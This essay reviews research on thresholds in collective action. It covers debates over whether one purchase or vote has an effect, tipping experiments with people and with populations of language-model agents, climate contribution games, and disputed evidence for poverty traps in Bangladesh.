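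Kagan imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens each time customers have bought 25. A customer who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one more chicken ordered. This holds for a crate of any size T, because (1/T) × T = 1. The actual effect of a purchase depends on the day's total. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher would order two crates even if one of them had stayed home, but if 75 do, one fewer buyer would mean one fewer crate. Kagan accepts that a customer who knew that exactly 66 others would buy a chicken could be sure of having no effect.

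Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replied that people often know enough about their situation for the expected effect of their choice to differ from the average effect. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gives the rest to a neighbour to burn. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. A customer who knows this can be practically certain that buying a shirt will not change the print run. Budolfson argues that meat supply chains contain similar slack, such as out-of-date meat that shops sell for dog food, and that the reliability of this slack matters more than its size.

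A small calculation can test both positions. One more sale causes Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts if exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt, and otherwise has no effect. The expected effect is therefore 5,000 shirts times the probability of that exact total. In the table, every total within the stated range is equally likely.

| What the customer knows about other sales | Chance that they total exactly 18,000 | Expected extra shirts |
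|---|---|---|
| Between 14,001 and 16,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Between 10,001 and 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| Between 15,501 and 20,500 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| Between 17,501 and 18,500 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| Exactly 18,000 | Certain | 5,000 |

Budolfson's answer is right for the customer in the top row, and Kagan's is right for the one in the middle row. Kagan's answer also holds for less informed customers if there are more thresholds. If selling more than 13,000 shirts also led Richard to print an extra 5,000, the expected effect in the second row would rise from 0.5 to 1. But no general argument can guarantee an expected effect near the average, because the expected effect depends on what people know about their distance from the nearest threshold. Richard's reliable slack has the same effect as the known minimum cost in the research example, since in both cases there is no chance that the threshold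 lies where the next contribution will fall.

How often real shoppers are in the top row is an empirical question. Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, begin with an economic estimate that for every extra chicken people buy, farmers eventually raise about 0.76 more. A million extra purchases would thus add about 760,000 chickens, so the million individual effects cannot all be far below 0.76. It remains possible that the next purchase is an unusually ineffective one. Isaacs and colleagues answer that shoppers know too little about national sales for this to make much difference. In their illustration, the annual American total is about 9.6 billion chickens, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Even if production rises in large jumps, the expected effect of buying one chicken is then at least

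0.76 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.68

Here 0.04 is the chance that the total falls in the most likely range one million wide, and 2 comes from assuming that a million purchases never add more than two million chickens. The figure is only illustrative, but the reasoning shows that smoothing works only when people's uncertainty about the total is wide compared with the distance between thresholds. In Richard's shop it is narrow.

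Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, adds that slack moves thresholds but doesn't remove them. People who learn exactly where the thresholds are will usually find that they are far from one, which lowers the expected effect of their act, but for the few who are close the expected effect rises greatly. Hedden doubts that even industry experts know where the thresholds in meat production lie, especially over the long run. This argument seems more convincing than Budolfson's for large anonymous markets, but Budolfson's is stronger where somebody publishes the numbers, as pollsters do before an election that one side is sure to win.

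*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that known slack can make a group's effort ineffective, not just an individual's. If Richard is about to sell 15,000 shirts, a fan club that buys another 2,000 will leave his print run unchanged, but one that buys 3,001 will raise it. Members of the smaller club cannot justify their purchases by their combined effect.

*Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives a different argument for contributing. Suppose polls in a voter's state give the better candidate between 56% and 64% of the vote. One more vote will almost certainly not change the result, but a person who decides to vote gains evidence that similar people will decide to vote too. That evidence is a reason to vote under evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that one would most like to learn one had performed. Under causal decision theory, which most of the debate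 assumes, only the effects of the vote itself matter. The evidential argument has force only if the potential contributors think alike, and it does not change the threshold they have to reach.

### When returns increase

Even with an unknown threshold, the first units of effort may be the least valuable. In the research example, nobody can succeed with less than 10 units, so the average return per unit starts at zero, rises to a peak at about 27 units, and then falls. Suppose a funder has 1,000 units and a hundred separate problems like this one. Giving 10 units to each would solve none of them, and spending everything on one problem would solve only that one. Ten problems with 100 units each would yield five solutions on average, and 37 problems with 27 units each would yield about eight. The funder should concentrate the money only enough to give each chosen problem a real chance.

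If the cost is known, the case for concentration is stronger, and a common rule for donors fails. The rule is to give each pound to whatever does the most good at the margin, which works well when returns diminish. But suppose a donor has 100 units, which would either complete a bridge worth 300 or buy laptops worth 1 for each unit spent. The first unit achieves nothing if it goes to the bridge, so a donor following the rule spends it on laptops, and does the same with every unit after that. The donor ends up with a benefit of 100 instead of 300. To avoid this, donors have to compare whole plans by what it would cost to give each project a good chance of completion and what completion would be worth.

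Increasing returns can also make gambling sensible. A donor with 50 units who can't raise more can buy laptops worth 50. A fair double-or-nothing bet would give the donor an even chance of funding a bridge worth 300, for an expected value of 150. Donor lotteries apply this idea by pooling small donations and letting one randomly chosen participant decide where all the money goes.

Donors can reduce the risk by coordinating. If ten donors with 10 units each choose ten different bridges, they build nothing, whereas together they could complete one. It makes sense for each to give only if the others will support the same bridge. Some fundraising platforms therefore collect pledges and take the money only if the total reaches a target, but this requires someone to know the target. When nobody does, a lone contribution may have a better expected return than it would if the threshold were known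 to be far out of reach. However, laboratory experiments have found that uncertainty about a threshold can also undermine the cooperation needed to cross it.

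## Laboratory experiments on critical mass and contribution thresholds

When a campaign stops halfway, whatever stopped it, such as a war or a shortage of money, may also explain how people fared afterwards. Experimenters in a laboratory can avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random, deciding how far each group gets, and comparing groups just below a suspected threshold with groups just above it.

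Some researchers plant a determined minority in a group and look for its critical mass, the size at which everyone else follows. Others tell the members of a group that they will lose money unless together they contribute a certain total, and see whether they reach it.

### Ten groups and a planted minority

*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, by Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), is the best-known search for a critical mass. They recruited 194 people online and randomly divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. Everyone in a group saw a picture of the same face. In each round, a computer randomly paired players, who each typed a name for the person in the picture. Each player earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, although nobody's total could fall below zero. Players then saw what their partner had typed, but not who the partner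 was.

Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers' confederates then all began to type a different name, such as "Mary", and kept doing so until the end. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and the old name survived. A few players switched, but most of them later switched back, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name in the final round. In the other five groups, 72% to 100% of the ordinary players adopted the new name when confederates made up 25% to 27% of the members, and all of them did when confederates made up 31%. In one pair of groups, the old name survived in one and was replaced in the other because the second had one more confederate.

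The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, so the threshold in these groups lay in between. Ten groups of this size cannot give a more precise estimate, because in a group of 20, four confederates are 20% and five are 25%.

Centola and colleagues had predicted a threshold of about this size from a simple model in which each player remembers the last M names they heard and types the most common one. With M set at 12, which the researchers estimated from earlier experiments, this rule predicted about 80% of players' choices.

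The outcome is so sensitive to the size of the minority because a larger minority makes early switches much more likely. At first only confederates use the new name, so a player switches only if at least seven of the last twelve names came from confederates. The chance of this for a given player is about 0.07% when confederates are 15% of the group, 1.4% when they are 25%, and 8.5% when they are 35%. Each player who switches then repeats the new name, which makes others more likely to switch. In a group with too few confederates, a convert usually hears the old name often enough to return to it before persuading anyone else.

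The payments also imply a benefit curve for changing the convention. If a share p of players uses the new name and the rest use the old one, two random players match with probability p² + (1 − p)², and average earnings per round are

10 × (1 − 2p)² cents

Players therefore earn 10 cents each when everyone uses the same name, 2.5 cents when a quarter or three-quarters have switched, and nothing when half have. They earn less during the switch than before it, and completing it only brings them back to 10 cents, because the names are equally good. If the new name were better, players would end up ahead, but they would still earn less at first.

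### What moves the threshold

Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not universal, and their simulations show how much the figure depends on the setting. The lowest figure in the table comes from the published supplement, where they also consider people who prefer one convention to the other.

| Setting in the simulation | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| Memory of 12 names, at least 1,000 people | 24% |
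| Memory of 4 names | just over 10% |
| Memory of 100 names | 40% |
| Each person meets only a few others | slightly lower, but above 20% |
| New convention worth twice as much as the old one | under 10% |

Longer memories raise the threshold because people have to hear the new name many more times before it outnumbers the old one. Group size hardly affects the threshold. In small groups, chance can decide whether a minority of a given size wins, but between 1,000 and 100,000 people the threshold stays at 24.2%.

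Time matters more than it appears from the table. If everyone comes to use the new name, nobody will hear the old one again, so the change is permanent. The old name can't become permanent in the same way, because the confederates never stop using the new one. In the model, even a small minority must therefore win eventually, but it may take an extremely long time. Even simulated minorities of 25% to 30% had not always won after 45 rounds, the average length of the real trials.

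Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, found something similar in simulations where people see only their neighbours and the committed minority can move around. In many versions the minority always won if the simulation ran long enough, so they measured how long it took. Critical mass therefore depends partly on the time allowed, and a group too small to change a convention within a year may still change it within twenty years.

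Players in the experiment also had no attachment to the old name, whereas people often defend real conventions. Estimates of critical mass outside the laboratory range from 0.3% of a population for some linguistic and social changes to 40% for women in corporate leadership.

### Predicting which societies change

In Centola's experiment, the researchers supplied the committed minority. In other settings, people have to volunteer for that role and accept what they lose by it. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler tested whether they could predict when enough people would volunteer. They describe their 2021 experiment on VoxEU, where economists summarise their research.

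The experiment had 54 societies of 20 people each. Members repeatedly chose between two behaviours and paid a penalty if they chose differently from most of the others. At first everybody preferred the established behaviour. Their preferences then shifted gradually, through a process they all knew about, until nearly everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched.

The benefits and penalties determined a tipping threshold, the share of people who must have switched before even a cautious member gains by joining them. Simulations predicted that a society would almost always change if this threshold was below 35%, and that the chance of change would fall quickly to zero as the threshold rose above that.

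| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | varied | 1 of 6 |
| Larger benefit or smaller penalty | 30% or 23% | 11 of 12 |
| Opinion poll or precise public information | 43% | 10 of 12 |

The prediction did well in the first and third rows. Its 35% figure is consistent with Centola's 25% because the two measure different things. Centola's figure is the share of committed people needed to convert a group, while the 35% is the highest threshold the payoffs can set before too few people are willing to go first.

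In the baseline societies, the share of members who had switched never rose above 20%, although most wanted the change by the end. When members could choose the penalty, five out of six societies still failed to change. Supporters of the old norm set high penalties at first, and supporters of change later did the same, to avoid the cost of failed attempts.

The last row is the most useful for anyone planning a campaign. These societies had the same payoffs as the baseline, but most of them changed once members had a poll or clear information about what others wanted. Andreoni and colleagues had found an easy way past a threshold that looked out of reach. When a society doesn't change, its members may be waiting for a signal, so we can't tell from their inaction how much effort a change would take.

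### Populations of AI agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeated the naming experiment with AI agents in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They created populations of 24 agents, all running on the same large language model. In each interaction, two agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a population.

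Populations of agents running on each of four models agreed on a letter, which took about 15 rounds for three of the models. The researchers then set up populations that already agreed on one of two letters and added committed agents, which always chose the other. The share of committed agents needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, a majority. In one case, a Llama 3.1 population abandoned its letter without any committed agents.

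The range is so wide because the populations favour some letters over others, even where a single agent shows no clear preference. Llama 3.1 agents with no history chose M over Q 51% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. But an agent that had chosen M and then Q, and failed to match both times, next chose M 85% of the time. When the order was Q and then M, it next chose Q only 45% of the time. Over many interactions, such differences push the population towards M and make agreement on M harder to overturn.

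In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (September 2026) used four other models to test whether the critical mass also depends on population size. In small populations, the critical mass could vary a lot from run to run, because agents had similar memories and a few chance meetings could sway everyone. As populations grew, the critical mass rose or fell, depending on the model and the two conventions, and then settled at a stable value. In Centola's model, by contrast, population size hardly affected the threshold.

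For large populations, Flint and colleagues used an equation that tracks the share of agents with each possible memory. They checked it against simulations, then applied it to every pairing of eight conventions. The table gives some results for a model from the company DeepSeek. The Roman numerals represent words for emotions.

| Change of convention | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| VI to V | 3% |
| V to VI | over 63% |
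| V to I | 21% |
| I to V | 29% |
| VIII to II | none needed |
| II to VIII | impossible at any size |

The critical mass needed to overturn a convention depends on both the established convention and the one replacing it, so a single figure for a population means little. A researcher who challenged convention V only with VI would find it almost impossible to overturn, while one who challenged it with I would find it fairly easy. Centola's simulations suggest the same is true for people, since doubling the value of the new convention cut the critical mass by more than half.

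In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) question whether these populations show anything spontaneous, arguing that the models may recognise the naming game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. Ashery and colleagues responded in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that such contamination can spoil some experiments but does not rule out real collective dynamics. They had already tried reworded prompts and random strings of characters in place of letters, and the populations still reached agreement and favoured some options over others.

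The reply is fairly convincing on critical mass. If the models were repeating the published result for humans, their thresholds should cluster near 25%, but they range from zero to well over half. That spread also makes the agents poor substitutes for people. Shymanski and colleagues call language-model simulations of society "still unreliable", and Ashery and colleagues say they do not treat their agents as stand-ins for human participants. The results are more useful as evidence about groups of AI agents, though the models tested are either small or more than two years old.

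### Games with a threshold in the rules

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) studied groups that have to reach a threshold together. They put students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten and gave each student €31, of which €11 was for buying poker chips to contribute to a joint project. A player could contribute ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every player €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. The chips represented cuts in greenhouse gas emissions and the €15 loss represented a climate catastrophe, though the instructions did not mention climate.

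Before contributing, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding. After five practice rounds with changing partners, they played once for money.

If all ten players contribute 15 chips, each finishes with €32.50. If nobody contributes, each finishes with €16. Both outcomes are stable. If nobody else contributes, a player can add at most 20 chips, far short of the 150 needed, and would only lose money by doing so. But if the group is about to reach exactly 150, a player who holds back one €1 chip loses €15.05. Players who trust each other therefore have a selfish reason to do their share.

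The goal in this game is partly divisible. Reaching 150 chips brings the group €75 through the small payments and €150 by preventing the loss, so a group that stops at 149 still gets about a third of the total benefit.

When players knew the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss makes no difference, according to both the theory and an earlier experiment by the same researchers. A loss equally likely to be €10 or €20 is, on average, worth as much to avoid as a loss of €15, and players still know exactly how many chips they need.

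Groups contributed much less when the threshold was uncertain. In another version, the computer drew the threshold at random from between 100 and 200 after players had contributed, and the average total fell from 151 chips to 77. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance of escaping it.

As with a research problem of unknown difficulty, not knowing the threshold smooths the expected return, so each chip between 100 and 200 has some value. Each one lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, on top of the usual €0.05. The group as a whole gets back €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the player who buys it gets back only €0.20. When the threshold was known, the sudden drop in return just below it made each player's last chip worth buying. When the drop is spread over a hundred chips, each player does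 better by letting others pay.

### The dividing line

The same reasoning predicts how much uncertainty a group can stand. If the possible thresholds cover a range R chips wide, an extra €1 chip within the range gives its buyer

15/R + 0.05 euros

This is at least €1 when R is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg tested ranges above and below this value, with ten groups per range.

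| Threshold | Buyer's gain from one more €1 chip | Average total | Groups certain to avoid the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 for the last chip needed | 150.9 | 8 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | 4 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | 0 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | 0 |

The six other groups in the second row each had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. In the third row, no group had any chance, because even the highest total, 139, was one chip below the bottom of the range. Widening the range by only ten chips took groups from usually coming close to full protection to never getting any.

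Pledges did not prevent the collapse in contributions. The average pledge rose from 14.7 chips with a known threshold to 15.8 with the widest range of possible thresholds, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. When the threshold was known, 98% of players kept their pledge, but only 18% did so with the widest range. In a questionnaire, most players facing the widest range said they had used their pledge to encourage others to contribute.

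An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg ran the game without the €15 loss, and groups contributed 49 chips on average. Adding a loss with a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 raised the average to 77. The extra chips earned the small payments but did almost nothing to prevent the loss. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries need some way to enforce their promises, and point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

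### Early warnings

If uncertainty about a threshold discourages cooperation, better information should help. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups knew from the start how wide the range was, but a real warning would reach people who had already been making decisions for years. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) therefore ran a ten-round game and gave some groups a warning halfway through.

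Each group had six players with $40 each. In every round, a player could contribute $0, $2 or $4. If the group's total ended up below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, with an average of $120. Some of these groups received a narrower range before the sixth round. The researchers compared how many groups contributed at least $120.

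| Information about the threshold | Groups contributing at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 30% |
| Narrowed halfway to $84 to $156 | 40% |
| Narrowed halfway to $108 to $132 | 70% |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, but the increase in success from 30% to 70% could be luck, since each condition had only ten groups. Only 20% of the groups that received this warning contributed the $132 (just $22 per player) that would have made them completely safe.

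These warnings confirmed the threshold that players already expected. Scientists might instead discover that a threshold is closer than people thought and takes more effort to avoid. The same researchers tested this case with 750 people in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (2026). Each condition had 25 groups of five players. Each player started with 40 tokens and could contribute up to four per round.

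| Information about the threshold | Reached 100 tokens | Reached 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100% | |
| 50 to 150 | 80% | |
| Exactly 150 | nearly all | 64% |
| 100 to 200 | nearly all | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 90% | 28% |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 100% | 36% |

Groups that received a warning contributed much more afterwards, but were not significantly more likely to reach 150 tokens than groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start. This was partly because the warning came late. Five players could contribute at most 100 tokens in the five remaining rounds, so a group that had contributed 50 before the warning could reach 150 only if everyone gave the maximum in every remaining round.

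Even groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 150 tokens failed 36% of the time. Hurlstone and colleagues believe this is the first experimental evidence that a known threshold may not be enough when reaching it is expensive. The payoffs help to explain this, because a higher threshold requires players not only to contribute more but also to be more confident that the group will succeed. If nobody contributes, each player keeps four tokens. A player who contributes a fair share of 30 keeps ten if the group succeeds but only one if it fails, so the contribution pays only if it gives the group at least a one-in-three chance of success. With a threshold of 100, the fair share is 20, and a one-in-nine chance is enough.

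### Thresholds in the results and thresholds in the rules

In Centola's experiment, the researchers paid people for matching names, and the 25% threshold emerged from how players responded to what they heard, not from the rules. This is good evidence that a group can have a critical mass that none of its members chose or knew about. In the contribution games, the researchers set the threshold in the instructions and found that cooperation breaks down quickly when players don't know what it is.

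Neither kind of experiment can show that a particular policy goal is indivisible. The critical mass in the naming game is a threshold in effort, the number of committed people needed to start a change. It doesn't measure what a partial change is worth. A partial change was worth so little in that game because the experimenters paid only for matching. Other changes have benefits that don't depend on matching. A campaign against smoking might need a critical mass before smoking becomes unusual, but each person who quits is healthier even if the campaign stalls. For the same reason, 25% is not an estimate of how many companies must adopt an AI safeguard before it does any good.

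The contribution games are informative about negotiations only if the real problem has a threshold like the one in the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg take theirs from research on past climates, which suggests that polar ice sheets became unstable somewhere between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The games cannot test that evidence. Hurlstone and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to match the tokens and ranges in their game to the costs and uncertainties that countries face. The finding that cooperation fails when uncertainty is wide is probably sound, but the formula for the dividing line shows that the width at which it fails depends on the payoffs. If the loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were €150 instead of €15, the line would move from about 16 chips to about 158, and cooperation could hold even at the widest range they tested.

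## The search for thresholds in poor households and ecosystems

Outside the laboratory nobody sets the threshold, so researchers have to infer it from what happens to people or places on either side of it. Development economists and ecologists have put the most work into this. The economists want to know whether a poor household needs some minimum of wealth before it can build up more, and the ecologists whether lakes, forests and reefs tolerate pollution or warming up to some level and then change abruptly. Both groups have struggled to tell real thresholds from ones their own methods created.

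### The test for a poverty trap

Some economists believe that many poor households are in a poverty trap, meaning that a household tends to get poorer below a certain level of wealth but would get richer if it started above that level. If so, a gift slightly too small to bring a household above that level does no lasting good, and help for that household is close to all-or-nothing.

A simple equation shows how a trap can arise. If K is the value of a household's productive assets, such as animals, tools and land, then

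K next year = s · A · f(K) + (1 − δ) · K

Here A · f(K) is what the household earns, s is the share of earnings it saves, and δ is the share of assets it loses each year to wear, illness or sale. The term A covers skill, soil, nearness to a market and anything else that makes one household more productive than another with the same assets.

Suppose a household loses a fifth of its assets each year. If it owns less than 9 units, it saves 1 unit a year. If it owns 9 or more, it can keep a cow and a cart to take the milk to market, so it saves 3. A household that starts with 8 units will have 7.4 after a year and 6.9 after two, and will end up near 5. One that starts with 10 will have 11, then 11.8, and will end up near 15. The gap between them grows from 2 units to 10, even though they differ only in their starting assets.

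To look for this pattern, economists plot each household's later assets against its current ones and draw a 45-degree line, on which assets stay the same. Households above the line are gaining assets and those below it are losing them. Without a trap, the curve through the data crosses the line once, from above, at the level that all households tend toward. With a trap, the curve is S-shaped and crosses three times: from above at a low level, from below at the threshold, and from above again at a high level.

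Thresholds are hard to detect in surveys because households move away from them, leaving few nearby to observe. The best survey evidence comes from places with only one way to make a living. *Poverty Traps* (Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) describes a 17-year record of 55 herding households in rural Ethiopia. Herds smaller than 15 to 20 cattle tended to shrink, while larger ones tended to grow. A herd below that size cannot support the seasonal move to better pasture. The sample is small, but the mechanism is plausible. Most poor people have more options than these herders, and surveys elsewhere have given mixed results.

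### Cows in Bangladesh

A large gift can move many households close to a suspected threshold at once. In *Why Do People Stay Poor?*, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2022) studied a programme of such gifts in the poorest districts of Bangladesh. BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, offered extremely poor women a choice of assets worth about 9,000 taka, or $490 adjusted for local purchasing power, and 91% of them chose a cow. The women also received training, and help with living costs for the first 40 weeks. Twenty of 40 areas, chosen at random, got the programme in 2007, and the other 20 had to wait. The researchers followed about 6,000 households for 11 years.

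The gift moved more than 3,000 households into a range of wealth where few villagers are found. In areas still waiting for the gift, only 5.9% of households gained as much. Four years later, the curve for the households with gifts was S-shaped and crossed the 45-degree line from below at 9,309 taka, slightly above the 9,000 taka price of a typical cow. Counting the gift, about two-thirds of these households had started above 9,309 taka. Their assets grew by 16% on average, while those of the remaining households fell by 14%.

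Most households below the threshold had missed it by about 300 taka, the price of a cart or a cattle shed. Balboni and colleagues think that a cow is profitable only with such equipment, and that the poorest women could neither borrow to buy it nor rent it for a day a week. A cart is an indivisible purchase. If this explanation is right, the escape from poverty is indivisible too, because there is no cheaper way to get the milk to market.

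The gifts were random but the 300 taka were not. A woman who already owned a cart might also have been healthier, better connected or more skilled with animals. Balboni and colleagues made three checks:

- In the waiting areas they looked at households that would have been above or below 9,309 taka if they had received a cow. These two groups did not diverge.
- They adjusted for age, schooling, literacy, health and state of mind, and the curve kept its shape.
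- They estimated separate thresholds for different kinds of household. Women with some schooling, for example, needed fewer assets to start growing. Among households with the same initial assets, those above the threshold for their kind still did better.

After 11 years, households that had started above the threshold had pulled further ahead of those below it, by about 10,700 taka in assets and 3,500 taka in yearly spending. Two years after the gift, though, their yearly spending had fallen by about 2,300 taka since the start, relative to the other households, probably because they were putting money into their animals. The households below the threshold lived somewhat better for a while as their assets ran down. So even if the trap is real, a gift that is too small still helps the family that gets it, but almost none of the benefit lasts.

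The high end of the curve is also only around $800 of assets, against $410 at the low end, as David McKenzie points out in the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*. So even a family that escaped this trap would still be poor.

If the threshold were real, a charity would know how to divide its budget. With 900,000 taka, it could give 200 families 4,500 taka each, which would leave nearly all of them below the threshold of 9,309 taka, or give about 94 families 9,600 taka each, which would lift all of them over it. The programme as a whole would still be divisible, like the national programme of a hundred bridges.

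### Seven programmes without a threshold

In a June 2026 draft, *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, Karlan, Raswan and Udry looked for the same pattern in seven similar programmes: one each in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru, and another BRAC programme in Bangladesh. None of the seven curves convincingly crossed the 45-degree line from below. Whatever households started with, their assets grew on average in Peru and Bangladesh and shrank in Ghana and India. In Ethiopia, Honduras and Pakistan, the curve crossed once, from above, as it does when there is no trap.

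Karlan and colleagues say that this does not rule out traps. Survey errors may have hidden a threshold, or the gifts may have left every household on the same side of it. In the original study, the gap in asset growth between households above and below the threshold was 0.30 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard error of 0.043. By a rough calculation, a programme with a tenth as many households, and otherwise the same, would have a standard error of about 0.14. The same gap would then be barely distinguishable from chance, and a gap half as large would usually be missed. Seven failures to find a threshold are therefore evidence against a large threshold, near the price of a cow or a few goats, that exists everywhere, but not against smaller or rarer ones.

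The more damaging part of the draft is about the original Bangladeshi data. Karlan and colleagues agree that the programme made people much better off on average, but they dispute the threshold, for two separate reasons.

### How a logarithm can make a threshold

Economists often measure wealth in logarithms, so that a doubling counts the same for a poor household as for a rich one. But zero has no logarithm, and 8.4% of the households reported owning no productive assets after four years. Balboni and colleagues therefore used log(x/1,000 + 1), where x is assets in taka. Apart from a constant, this is the same as adding 1,000 taka to each household's assets before taking the logarithm.

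The choice of 1,000 can matter more than it seems to, as an invented example shows. Ten households start with 10,000 taka each. Nine end up with 12,000, and one loses everything.

| Scale | Change for each of the nine | Change for the household that loses everything | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taka | +2,000 | −10,000 | +800 |
| log(x/10,000 + 1) | +0.10 | −0.69 | +0.02 |
| log(x/1,000 + 1) | +0.17 | −2.40 | −0.09 |
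| log(x/100 + 1) | +0.18 | −4.62 | −0.30 |
| log(x + 1) | +0.18 | −9.21 | −0.76 |

The households are the same in every row, but the average shows growth in the first two rows and decline in the other three. A smaller divisor gives the one ruined household more weight. It also lowers the left of the curve, where more households end up with nothing, more than the right. It can therefore push the left end below the 45-degree line while the right end stays above it.

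Karlan and colleagues found roughly this in the real data. Households' assets grew on average at every starting level with a divisor of 10,000 or with plain taka, and shrank at every level with a divisor of 1. Of the versions in their main comparison, only the divisor of 1,000 produced a crossing. They suggest that a reported zero usually means the survey missed a few cheap tools, which they estimate from other surveys to be worth about 100 taka. Adding 100 taka to everyone's assets also gives a curve that never crosses the line.

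In *Why do people stay poor?*, a reply to an earlier version of the draft, Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues (2026) accept that the curve moves up and down with the scale. They say this is because an average in taka describes the mean household, which a few big successes can pull up, while an average of logarithms describes the median one. When they handled the zeros differently, by assuming that every household owned at least the cheapest asset reported by any poor household in its subdistrict, the crossing reappeared.

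The point about the median holds only if the logarithms are spread evenly around their middle, and a cluster of households at zero makes that unlikely. In the table, the median household became 20% richer, while the average on the scale with 1,000 fell. Karlan and colleagues also estimated the median directly and found growth on both sides of 9,309 taka, with faster growth above it. The difference is real, but it isn't a trap, because households below the line were getting richer too.

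### Carts or places

The other objection concerns why some households were above 9,309 taka to begin with. Balboni and colleagues calculated a household's assets after the gift by adding the typical local price of a cow to what it already had. Cow prices varied a good deal from area to area, and nearly half of the households lived where the price alone was above the threshold, so they counted as above it whether or not they owned a cart.

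The clearest sign of this comes from the 1,549 households that reported no assets before the gift. The original method placed 769 of them above the threshold and 780 below it, purely because of where they lived. Karlan and colleagues found much the same long-run gap between these two groups as in the full sample. Carts and sheds cannot explain the gap, since none of these women reported owning any.

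Areas with expensive cows also tended to have more electricity, better-educated heads of household and less river erosion, which washes away farmland. Poor households there gained assets faster in the villages that had not yet received the programme. When Karlan and colleagues drew separate curves for areas with cheap and expensive cows, the steep stretch near 9,309 taka disappeared from both. Part of the 11-year result also depended on three households that had gained land worth between 2 and 5 million taka. Without them, the gap in assets fell by more than half and could have been due to chance, although the gap in spending remained.

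Geography may not fully explain these results. An expensive cow may be a better cow, in which case the women who received one got a larger gift and may have crossed a real threshold. Karlan and colleagues also acknowledge that geography is not much use for predicting which individual households will prosper. But we can no longer rely much on the 9,309 figure, because it depends on a constant that the researchers could have chosen differently and on a measure of wealth that mixes what a household owns with where it lives.

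### When households differ

In their reply, Balboni and colleagues put less weight on the curve than they did in their original article. They argue that if households differ in ways researchers can't see, an S-shaped curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for a poverty trap.

The two savings rules in the earlier example show why. Suppose now that they belong to different kinds of household. Less productive households always save 1 unit a year and tend towards 5, whatever they start with, while more productive ones always save 3 and tend towards 15. Nobody is in a trap. But the more productive households are more common among the better-off, so a researcher who can't tell the two kinds apart sees this:

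| Assets now | Share of households that are more productive | Average assets a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 7.5 | 10% | 7.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 12.5 | 90% | 12.8 |
| 15 | 100% | 15.0 |

The average curve is S-shaped and crosses the 45-degree line from below at 10. A charity that relied on this curve might lift less productive households from 5 to 12, but they would then slide back. If productive households dominate the sample, the average curve can instead lie entirely above the line and hide the trap that other households are in.

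Bandiera and colleagues describe a test that avoids some of these problems. It measures only the share of households at each level of wealth that lost assets, not the size of their gains or losses. Without a trap, better-off households should be more likely to lose assets, because many of them have just had a good year. If the share suddenly drops at some level of wealth, there may be a threshold there. The choice of scale cannot affect the result, because a household that lost assets measured in taka also lost assets measured in logarithms. The test found no trap in data on 7,500 rural Indian households over about 30 years. Upper-caste families tended towards a level of wealth three times that of disadvantaged families, and each group stayed near its own level.

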